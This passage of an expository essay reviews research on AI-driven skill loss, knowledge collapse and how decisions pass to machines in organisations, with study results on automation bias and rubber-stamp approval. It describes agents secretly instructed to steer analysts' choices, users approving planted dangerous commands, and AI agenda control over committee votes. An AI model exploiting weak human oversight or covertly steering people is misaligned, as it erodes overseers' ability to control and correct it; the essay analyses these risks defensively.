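If the AI's skill is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the learner who began with a skill of 0.4 and delegated 20 per cent of her tasks, and who did well with the weaker AI, reaches about 0.47 and then loses all her skill. She starts to rely on the AI less only after she has overtaken it, and a better AI is harder to overtake. As her skill rises, it also takes less delegation to stop her progress, because she has less left to learn and more to forget. Delegating a third of her tasks cancels her learning at a skill of 0.5, and delegating a quarter cancels it at 0.6.

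Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, the boundary never moves in the learner's favour as the AI's skill rises. Any learner who starts out less than perfect and delegates at all would fall on the losing side if the AI were skilled enough. If the AI keeps improving, the boundary can also move past a learner who was safe when she began. A learner who overestimates the AI's skill faces the same boundary as if the AI were really that good.

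Faster forgetting also widens the range of starting conditions that lead to low skill. Adjusting reliance quickly hurts a learner who is still weaker than the AI, because she hands over her work sooner, but it helps a learner who is already better than the AI.

Adding a penalty for delegation has the same effect as making the AI weaker. An AI with a skill of 0.6 has an average error of 0.16. If each use carried an extra penalty of 0.09 on the same scale, the AI would be only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5, whose error is 0.25, and the learner in the example would become skilled again. The penalty could come from a rule, an inconvenience, or her own concern for her future skill. Practising alone before getting access to AI could also put her on the side of the boundary where she becomes skilled.

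### When a manager foresees the loss

Huang and Vishnoi's learner looks only at who is doing better now. Caosun and Aral (2026) show in *The Augmentation Trap* that even a person who foresees the loss of skill may choose it. In their model, a decision-maker knows exactly how AI will affect a worker's skill and sets the share of AI use, u, to maximize the value of output over time, with later output counting for less than present output.

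Without AI, the worker's output equals her skill, S. With AI, it is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where α is what the AI contributes whoever uses it, β is how strongly its contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ reflects the fact that people delegate the most suitable tasks first, so that each further task brings a smaller gain. Her skill moves towards her full potential multiplied by 1 − u. If she uses AI for half her work, she ends up with half her potential skill.

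In one example, a fully skilled worker starts with an output of 1, and α, β and γ all equal 1. The decision-maker discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, and skill moves towards its new level at 30 per cent a year. The best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output jumps to 1.11, declines as skill fades, falls below 1 after about seven years, and settles at 0.98. Adopting AI is rational even though it ends in lower output, because the seven better years come first and outweigh the small permanent loss that follows.

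If the worker made this choice herself, she would not be worse off over her whole career by her own standards, because she could choose no AI. She can be worse off when someone with a shorter horizon decides for her. A manager who expects to stay for three years would set AI use at about 26 per cent. Output would first rise to 1.19 and later settle at 0.93. For a worker who discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, anything above 25 per cent is worse than no AI, so the manager's choice puts her in what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap.

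In this example her lifetime loss is well under 1 per cent. It would be larger if she valued her skill for reasons the manager ignores, such as being able to find another job. That reason matters more to an engineer in a city with many employers than to one in a town with a single large company.

Caosun and Aral also find that feedback can counteract skill loss. When β is above 1, skilled people gain most from AI, so a worker who loses skill finds the AI less useful, uses it less, and recovers some of her skill. When β is below 1, the AI partly replaces skill, and the least skilled rely on it most. If this effect is strong enough, the workforce splits. In one illustration, where full skill is 5, workers who start below 1.67 lose all their skill and those who start above it reach 5. The threshold is higher when a manager with a shorter horizon decides how workers use AI, so the same worker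 could become an expert or lose all her skill depending on who makes that decision.

More capable tools do not always have a lower β. Caosun and Aral cite a study by Sarkar (2026) in which experienced programmers accepted more suggestions from AI agents than novices did, while novices accepted more from simple autocompletion. An agent can do more of the work, but it may take experience to give it a good task and recognise a good result.

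In this model, warning managers about skill loss would achieve nothing, because managers already know about it. Caosun and Aral suggest periodically testing workers without AI, tying part of a manager's pay to the later skills of the people she supervised, and having workers reason through a problem before they see the AI's output. They concede that their model leaves out AI that teaches and new skills people might gain by using AI.

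### When a community stops adding to what it knows

A person may keep her own skills and still depend on what others have worked out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a collapse of the knowledge a community shares.

The model includes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how diseases work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. A good decision needs both, and in the model context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, because nobody can tell what the symptoms mean without knowing how diseases work.

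People acquire both through the same effort, but only the context-specific part rewards them directly. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault gets a working system. If she also posts an explanation online, thousands of others may benefit, but she gains little. In the model, people therefore ignore the public benefit when they decide how hard to work.

Personalised AI advice gives people context-specific knowledge, so they put less effort into learning and add less to general knowledge. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so it shrinks unless people renew it. As it shrinks, context-specific knowledge becomes less useful, which gives people even less reason to learn.

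Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4, at which a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

The threshold elasticity of 4 comes from what happens when very little general knowledge is left. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge, X, by how precisely the community knows the general facts. The effort needed to keep a small stock from shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people make only halves, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, the effort they make falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

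If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge never disappears, though the community ends up with less of it when AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4, a community loses all its general knowledge unless it starts with enough. More accurate AI raises the amount it needs at the start, and beyond a certain accuracy, every community loses all its general knowledge no matter how much it starts with.

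More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off. In an invented example, a decision succeeds only if a person gets both the general and the context-specific knowledge right. With weak AI, people get the general part right 90 per cent of the time and the context-specific part 60 per cent, so they succeed in 54 per cent of cases. With better AI, the figures are 85 and 80 per cent, and success rises to 68 per cent. Very accurate AI raises the context-specific figure to 95 per cent, but people learn so little that the general figure drops to 50 per cent, and success falls to about 48. Each person is still right to use the most accurate AI available, because she can't restore the general knowledge by herself, but the people who come after her are worse off because she didn't contribute to it.

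Acemoglu and colleagues draw two policy conclusions. The first is that better ways of sharing what people have learned always help, because they make each person's effort more useful to others and give everyone more reason to learn. The second is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose by adding random noise. A regulator would first suppress personalised advice completely until general knowledge had recovered, then allow it up to the most beneficial level of accuracy.

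Relying on that second policy would be risky. When elasticity is above 4 and sharing is very effective, the best accuracy is at least 80 per cent of the level at which collapse becomes certain, so a regulator who overestimated the best accuracy by a quarter could cause collapse. Doctors and patients would also have to accept worse advice today for the sake of people in the future. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the proposal politically infeasible and would instead put the effort into collecting and sharing knowledge that people have checked.

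### Stack Overflow as a partial test

In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi report this finding from Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024). The decline has continued since. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

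This is fairly good evidence for one step of the argument, that people contribute less in public when they can get a private answer. It doesn't show that programmers as a group know less, or that a shortage of shared knowledge has made them less willing to learn. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning programmers used to share in public may have moved to private chats, company wikis and AI training data. If it is used for training, one programmer's solution might still reach others through the next model, but they could no longer read the discussion that led to it.

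People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems. If they published what they learned, the public stock of knowledge could grow even while the number of simple questions fell. Kallel and El Louadi regard this as a potential refutation of the mechanism, which would fail if people systematically put their freed effort into work that adds to public knowledge.

### Assumptions that decide the result

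None of the three models uses measured values for its main parameters. Huang and Vishnoi say theirs describes possible patterns rather than making a forecast, and Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical. Kallel and El Louadi complain that social media posts nevertheless presented the knowledge-collapse paper as mathematical proof that AI would destroy human knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues identify the elasticity of effort as the most important unknown. It probably differs between fields, because curiosity, professional standards and job requirements can all keep people learning when the immediate reward falls. They mention, for example, that medicine requires a minimum number of years of training. So collapse might be possible in some fields but not others. The critical value of 4 also depends on how closely private effort and public contributions move together.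 If contributions rose only with the square root of effort, the critical value would be 8.

History also suggests that the collapse case is missing something. In the model, when the elasticity of effort is above 4, a community with almost no general knowledge falls back to none even without AI. But people once had almost no general knowledge of medicine and built it up. Either effort is less elastic than the collapse case requires, or some people add to general knowledge for reasons the model leaves out.

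Hollis Robbins makes the second argument in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the model is identical and works only for a private reward, so it has no older experts who care mainly about passing on what they know. Robbins compares such experts to grandmothers, who in many societies have spent their later years supporting their families. If these experts keep contributing when everyone else stops, general knowledge cannot fall to zero.

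The mathematics supports this, and the original paper contains nearly the same result. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include a steady supply of general knowledge produced by AI, the lowest stable level rises above zero, though it could still be very low if the supply is small. Robbins's argument is also stronger for the next few decades than for the long run, because fewer of today's beginners may become experts.

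The main version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false in some fields. AI systems can make discoveries by themselves where a computer can check the answer, as in games and mathematical proofs, and Go professionals have played better since superhuman programs appeared. In an extended version that includes knowledge produced by AI, more accurate personal advice still reduces what people contribute. How much of that reduction AI makes up for is likely to differ between mathematics and fields such as social work, where nobody can check an answer quickly.

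Acemoglu and colleagues' equations keep the accuracy of AI advice constant even as human knowledge disappears. Kallel and El Louadi describe a version in which the advice gets worse too, because AI draws on that same human knowledge. They treat the worsening advice as part of the decline, but it could also slow the decline, since unreliable advice would give people more reason to learn for themselves.

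Huang and Vishnoi's model has a different problem. The factor θ(1 − θ) in its skill equation makes learning almost stop when skill is near zero. Without AI, someone with a skill of 0.01 learns about fifteen times more slowly than someone with a skill of 0.4, and someone with a skill of exactly zero never learns anything, although every child starts with no skill at reading or arithmetic. Huang and Vishnoi chose the factor to keep skill within its limits and do not claim that people learn this way.

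This choice affects what the model implies about never-skilling. Huang and Vishnoi conclude that beginners are especially vulnerable because even modest delegation can trap them at low skill. Without the factor, both stable outcomes remain, but a complete beginner who delegates only a little can become skilled, and a person who has lost all her skill starts to recover as soon as she practises again. Caosun and Aral's equation has no such factor. With the learning rate in the example above, a worker who stops using AI regains half the lost skill in about 2.3 years. The tipping point is therefore a more robust result than the idea that people cannot recover once they fall below it.

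Huang and Vishnoi's main version also assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's work. When they add such learning, the worst outcome improves but does not disappear. If people learned from delegated tasks as strongly as they forgot, a fully dependent person would keep half the AI's skill, and may still have trouble checking its work.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people have long raised similar alarms about new technologies. That history is a reason to be suspicious of confident predictions, but it cannot be used to determine how readily people change the amount of effort they make.

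### How to estimate the missing numbers

Huang and Vishnoi propose estimating Δ and κ by following the same people over many similar tasks. Researchers would record which tasks each person delegates, how well she does the others, and how well the AI does alone. They would also need to give her randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because she might otherwise keep only the easy tasks for herself and appear more skilled than she is.

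Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the method with made-up data in which a person's skill falls from 0.70 to 0.68 over a period when she delegates 20 per cent of her tasks. Putting these figures into the skill equation gives a Δ of about 2.4. Over the same period, her delegation to an AI with a skill of 0.8 rises from 20 to 24 per cent, which gives a κ of about 5. One such period would be far too noisy to trust, so the real calculation would combine many.

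Estimating Δ and κ would not by itself show that a tipping point exists, because average skill could fall with or without one. For a better test, researchers could take people of similar skill, randomly make some of them wait a few months for access to AI, and then let everyone use it freely. If the gap in skill between the groups then closed, early habits would not matter much. If it widened, especially among people near the predicted boundary, that would be good evidence for a trap. Huang and Vishnoi say their mechanism would be in doubt if early reliance had no effect on later skill, or if better AI did not shift the boundary.

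Caosun and Aral suggest varying the amount or kind of AI use at random within a firm and testing workers without AI every six months. They also propose judging some managers on short-term results and others over several years, to see whether the first group promotes AI use more strongly and leaves workers with less skill. When an AI service breaks down, researchers could compare workers who rely on it with colleagues who don't, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

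To measure the elasticity in the knowledge-collapse model, researchers would need a different experiment, in which they change the accuracy of AI advice or the reward for learning and measure how much effort people still make. They would have to repeat it in several professions. Kallel and El Louadi think researchers could use field data to estimate this elasticity and how fast general knowledge goes out of date. They expect it to be harder to measure how much one person's effort adds to what everyone knows, since a programmer who solves a problem in a private chat may leave no public trace of it.

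## How decisions pass to machines inside organisations

The learners in most of those models chose how much work to delegate. An employee often has less choice, because her manager buys the software, sets her targets and decides which cases she sees. Decisions can therefore pass to a machine when an organisation rearranges its work, even if no employee becomes lazier or less skilled.

### Five stages of a loan decision

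In the earlier example of the bank whose credit officers use software that predicts defaults, the software's estimates are only advice at first. An officer reads an application, forms a view and then looks at the estimate. She controls the decision and the reasons for it. If the software's predictions prove better than hers, the bank has good reason to give them more weight.

The bank then makes the software's advice the default. Each application arrives marked "approve" or "decline", and an officer who disagrees has to write down why. She can still reverse any decision, but doing so takes time. If a borrower defaults, people blame the software if she followed its advice, but they blame her if she overrode it. She may therefore follow the software even when she thinks her own judgement is slightly better.

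Because each application now takes less work, the bank gives her more of them. When she judged 10 a day, she had 48 minutes for each. With 200 a day she has less than two and a half, so she approves them in bulk. She can stop a batch or pull out a file that looks odd, but she can't judge every loan, so her oversight of most of them is nominal. Her manager notices that she changes almost nothing, but that would happen whether the software was excellent or she had stopped looking.

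The bank therefore stops showing her ordinary applications and sends her only exceptions, such as very large loans and cases where the software is unsure. She may do better work because she has more time for difficult files. But she never sees ordinary applications where the software is confident but wrong. She may also have no say in what counts as an exception, though that now determines which applications she sees. Each improvement in the software gives the bank a reason to send her fewer applications.

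In the end nobody reviews individual loans. People at the bank still choose the aim, such as a maximum default rate, and can switch the software off. But they can only partly judge it by its results, because the bank learns which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Software that wrongly rejected everyone from one district could still have a low default rate. Mistakes by automated systems can do great harm. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, a Dutch system that tracked welfare benefits with minimal human intervention led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families.

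*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can keep their agency without supervising every action, so even this last stage need not be a handover. The bank's directors would still be in charge if they understood the software, tested samples of its decisions and dealt with complaints. But they would lose control if those tasks passed to software through the same five stages, until it proposed the targets, chose the samples and answered the complaints while the directors signed its reports.

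Organisations can stop at any stage of handing over decisions, or skip some stages. Card companies have long let software block suspicious payments immediately, because a customer at a till can't wait for a person to check the payment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities.

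### Automation bias

Automation bias can make people miss problems that a machine fails to report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the relevant events. Students whose aid usually alerted them to events responded correctly to only 59 per cent of those it failed to report.

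People also accept wrong advice. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, describes five experiments that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro released in July 2026. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could say that they didn't know. When an AI gave them deliberately wrong hints, they chose that option far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. But the experiments show the worst case because the hints were always wrong, whereas people who rely on a real assistant also benefit when it is right.

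Doctors do better than that, but wrong advice from AI still affects their diagnoses. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Half received advice from ChatGPT with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the others received advice without those errors. The first group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 85 per cent. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

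Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make them a reliable check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated the scan correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent. If relying on AI also erodes the skill needed to check it, experienced radiologists may come to perform more like inexperienced ones.

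Professionals also follow AI on questions that have more than one reasonable answer. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical task with the help of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They assessed a fictional advice programme for farms and made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers had instructed each agent to argue for a randomly chosen option, but did not let it misrepresent the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected without any influence.

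Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its arguments. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, says that they switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from.

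An analyst may reasonably accept a sound argument from her assistant, or take the method it recommends when she sees little difference between two. The agent also had less effect on the final recommendation than on the choice of method, because the recommendation depended more on the numbers. When the agent favoured measuring the effect on all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the other approach. TecnoAndroid reports that in the main analysis a difference this large could fairly easily have been due to chance. Still, whoever sets an agent's preferences could decide which methods a whole profession uses, while each professional believed she had chosen for herself.

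### What approval is worth

Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, so there is unusually good data on bulk approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August. A high rate is only weak evidence that users approved requests without checking them, because most of the commands were probably safe.

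Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

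A reviewer can overrule a machine that is right, as well as miss its errors. Suppose the bank's software misjudges 50 of 1,000 applications. An officer who catches 14 per cent of those mistakes corrects 7. If she also reverses 2 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 mistakes, and the bank ends up with 62 instead of 50.

Something like this seems to be common. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. This research gives a manager a respectable reason to remove the officer, at least if she counts only mistakes. The officer may still be useful in other ways, such as hearing an applicant's side of the story or noticing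 changes in how the software behaves.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring a person to approve decisions can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting software decide who gets a benefit can say that a caseworker always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the caseworker takes the blame for a system she didn't choose or understand.

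Green would require the agency to show that the software suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice, and would let the public examine the evidence before the agency adopted the system. The experiments support his claims about what people can't do, but gathering this evidence takes time, and if the existing human decisions are bad, people would suffer from them in the meantime. An official who catches only blatant errors is also still better than no check at all, provided that she doesn't introduce many errors of her own and nobody mistakes her for a full safeguard.

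### How much people delegate to AI agents

*Unmitigated?* cites US Census figures showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August. These figures don't measure which stage the companies have reached. The most detailed evidence on that comes from Anthropic's records of how people, mostly programmers, use its products.

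Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. People with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The longest turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1 per cent of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

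But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, since someone who approves each step has less reason to interrupt. However, only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning, in which case experience didn't cause the whole difference.

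Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest (87 per cent). Claude made these classifications itself, from records that often don't show what the customer does with the result. The human in the loop may also do no more than click "approve".

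A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people generally decided what to build and the agent decided how. The line between these decisions is not always clear. For example, how to measure a farm's productivity seems to be a question of method, but the answer can affect whether a programme survives.

Anthropic has also looked for harm to people's judgement outside work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. It estimated that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Such cases were rare in software development, which made up around 40 per cent of the conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), adds that this potential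 appears to be increasing. The study found lower rates of actual disempowerment than of severe potential for it. It also tells us little about organisations, where people can lose control of a decision without holding any false beliefs.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. The figure should be treated with caution because Anthropic was assessing itself and used its own models to make the ratings. It also doesn't measure how closely people supervise the work. Claude could be leading the work whether a researcher questions every experiment or only glances at a weekly summary.

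### Counting who can decide

Measures such as approval rates describe one person working with one machine, but groups make many important decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how much control people in a group keep. Their report for the American research institute RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

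The central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree. A minimal coalition is one that would no longer be decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In an invented example, the bank's largest loans go to a five-member committee that decides by majority vote. Any three members can carry a vote, and there are ten possible groups of three. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

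| Members of the committee | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Four people, one AI system | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems that vote independently | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Two people, three copies of one system that always vote alike | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With two AI systems on the committee, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can win without an AI vote only if all three agree. In the last row, a single system decides every loan, however the two people vote. Copies of one model could vote differently if they received different information, so the number of seats alone doesn't determine how much power a system has. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises the same concern for society as a whole, arguing that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions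 of different people used to make.

Moon and Boudreaux call the change in the table AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain decision-making power. People can also lose control through disenfranchisement, when an organisation removes them from the decision. If the bank cut its committee from five people to three, any two could decide. Only three minimal coalitions would remain, all of them human, but two people would have lost their say.

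The remaining route, agenda control, can work without changing the membership. Suppose a committee of five has to choose whether to lend a spare sum to shops, farms or house builders. Two members prefer shops to farms and farms to builders. Another two prefer farms to builders and builders to shops. The fifth prefers builders to shops and shops to farms. In a vote between two options, shops beat farms by three to two, farms beat builders by four to one, and builders beat shops by three to two. Software that chooses which two options reach the committee can therefore make any of the three win, even though only people vote and they vote freely. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had left out.

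The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. This threatens human agency only if the coalition contains few people or none. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, but it includes every juror.

Nominal oversight is harder to fit into the model. In the committee with three people and two AI seats, suppose both AI seats belong to copies of the same system and one of the people always follows its advice. The system then wins every vote, even though people hold a majority of the seats. To detect this, the bank would have to study how the members make their decisions. Boudreaux suggests warning signs that would partly help: how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

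Boudreaux also gives three reasons people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skill to use it, and removing the systems would be costly and complex. These reasons may be right, but they don't follow from the mathematics. If the bank's directors can still vote next week to give all five committee seats to people, they have only delegated the committee's decisions.

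### When delegation improves decisions

People have always delegated decisions to others who know more. Patients let surgeons decide where to cut, and ministers rely on officials to draft laws. A person who insisted on judging everything herself would have less control over her life, because she would spend it on details. Delegating to AI can likewise let people do more. Boudreaux himself says his agency has in many ways grown with AI, since he can now build apps and simulations.

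Machines can also be better at the decision itself. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm that decided which defendants to jail before trial. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without raising crime. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court, and nobody tested the algorithm in a courtroom. But if the estimates are even roughly right, leaving every decision to judges keeps many people in jail for no benefit.

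Delegation can also work while people remain in charge. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible scams. Security analysts who used it were 77 per cent more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real scams per minute. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The task also suits delegation because experts can usually establish whether an email was a scam.

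Comparing AI with human experts is less reassuring where nobody can check the result. The sociologist Max Weber observed early in the twentieth century that a politician facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts. Economists describe a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts on another's behalf may have different aims and know things the other doesn't. Societies have dealt with it through institutions such as auditors, courts, professional licences and a free press. The history of bureaucracy suggests that people can delegate a great deal and stay in charge, as long as they build institutions to watch whoever acts for them.

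Those institutions partly depend on features of human agents that AI systems may lack. An official who receives an outrageous order can refuse it or tell a journalist. Officials' mistakes also vary from person to person, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from the study of organisations the term "zone of indifference", which means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They warn that in a long chain of AI agents, each passing work to the next, a small misunderstanding could spread because no agent questions it.

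### Remedies

One way to counter automation bias is to make people judge a case before they see the machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first on 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. With these methods, people followed wrong advice less often than when they simply received advice with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

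Boudreaux does this himself, setting out his own ideas before he asks a model anything. But the analysts' trial suggests this may not help much, since people who had already stated a preference often gave it up when the agent disagreed. Judging independently also takes time, which an officer with 200 applications a day doesn't have. The bank could ask its officers to judge a small random sample of applications without the software, to learn how their judgments compare with the software's.

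An organisation can also measure its oversight by planting known errors, as the study of dangerous commands did. Airports have done this for years by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. If the bank planted bad loans and its officers approved most of them, it would learn, before a real mistake did any damage, that their approval gave little protection. The test would provide the evidence that Green wants from public agencies, though it wouldn't show the bank how to improve.

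Asking people fewer and better questions might also help. Claude Code's users refuse only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. They may want to change plans more often, but the contrast suggests that people pay attention when their answer matters. Tomašev and colleagues recommend matching supervision to the task, with tighter control when an action is hard to reverse and more thorough checking when its result is hard to verify. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when an instruction is ambiguous, which helps only if the agent recognises the ambiguity.

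Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, such as those in government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule depends on the minimum it sets. In the committee with three people and two AI systems, requiring every winning coalition to include one person would change nothing, because any three members already include one. Requiring two people would exclude the three coalitions that consist of one person and both AI systems, leaving seven. Neither rule would prevent the people from voting as the software advises. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, argue similarly that in workplaces, keeping a worker involved is not inherently safe, because overreliance can weaken the worker's skill and oversight. They base this mostly on risk scenarios written by a language model,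 so it is a plausible warning rather than a measurement.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

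These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act requires more than a formal sign-off, which answers part of Green's criticism. But being aware of automation bias doesn't remove it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A bank might comply by training its officers and giving them a way to reverse decisions, even if they had only two minutes for each file and almost never reversed one.

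An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may already limit that kind of arrangement. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The score can therefore fall under the law even if an employee of the lender signs the final refusal.

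## Why competition could spread the handover through a whole society

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers with planted bad applications and employs enough staff to judge applications without the software. A rival can save money by doing neither. If the rival uses the savings to offer cheaper loans, the careful bank loses customers. Competition could therefore push organisations to hand over more decisions than anyone in them wants, and governments could face the same pressure from other governments.

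### Two banks that would both rather wait

In an invented example, two banks in one city each earn 10 million euros a year, and people decide on their loans. A bank that hands the decisions to software saves 4 million in salaries. If its rival still relies on people, it also takes customers worth 1 million from that rival. But each handover costs both banks 3 million, because fewer people in the city learn to judge a loan and both banks sometimes need to hire such people. Their yearly profits, in millions, would be these:

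| | Bank B keeps people | Bank B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps people | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| Bank A hands over | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 million more by handing over, and B is in the same position. So both hand over and earn 8 million each, although each would have earned 10 million if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if the managers aren't short-sighted, because a manager who foresees the outcome still can't stop the other bank from handing over.

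With the other figures unchanged, the dilemma exists only if each handover costs each bank between 2 and 5 million. If the cost were 1 million, both banks would end up with 12 million, more than if neither had handed over. If it were 6 million, even a bank acting alone would lose by handing over.

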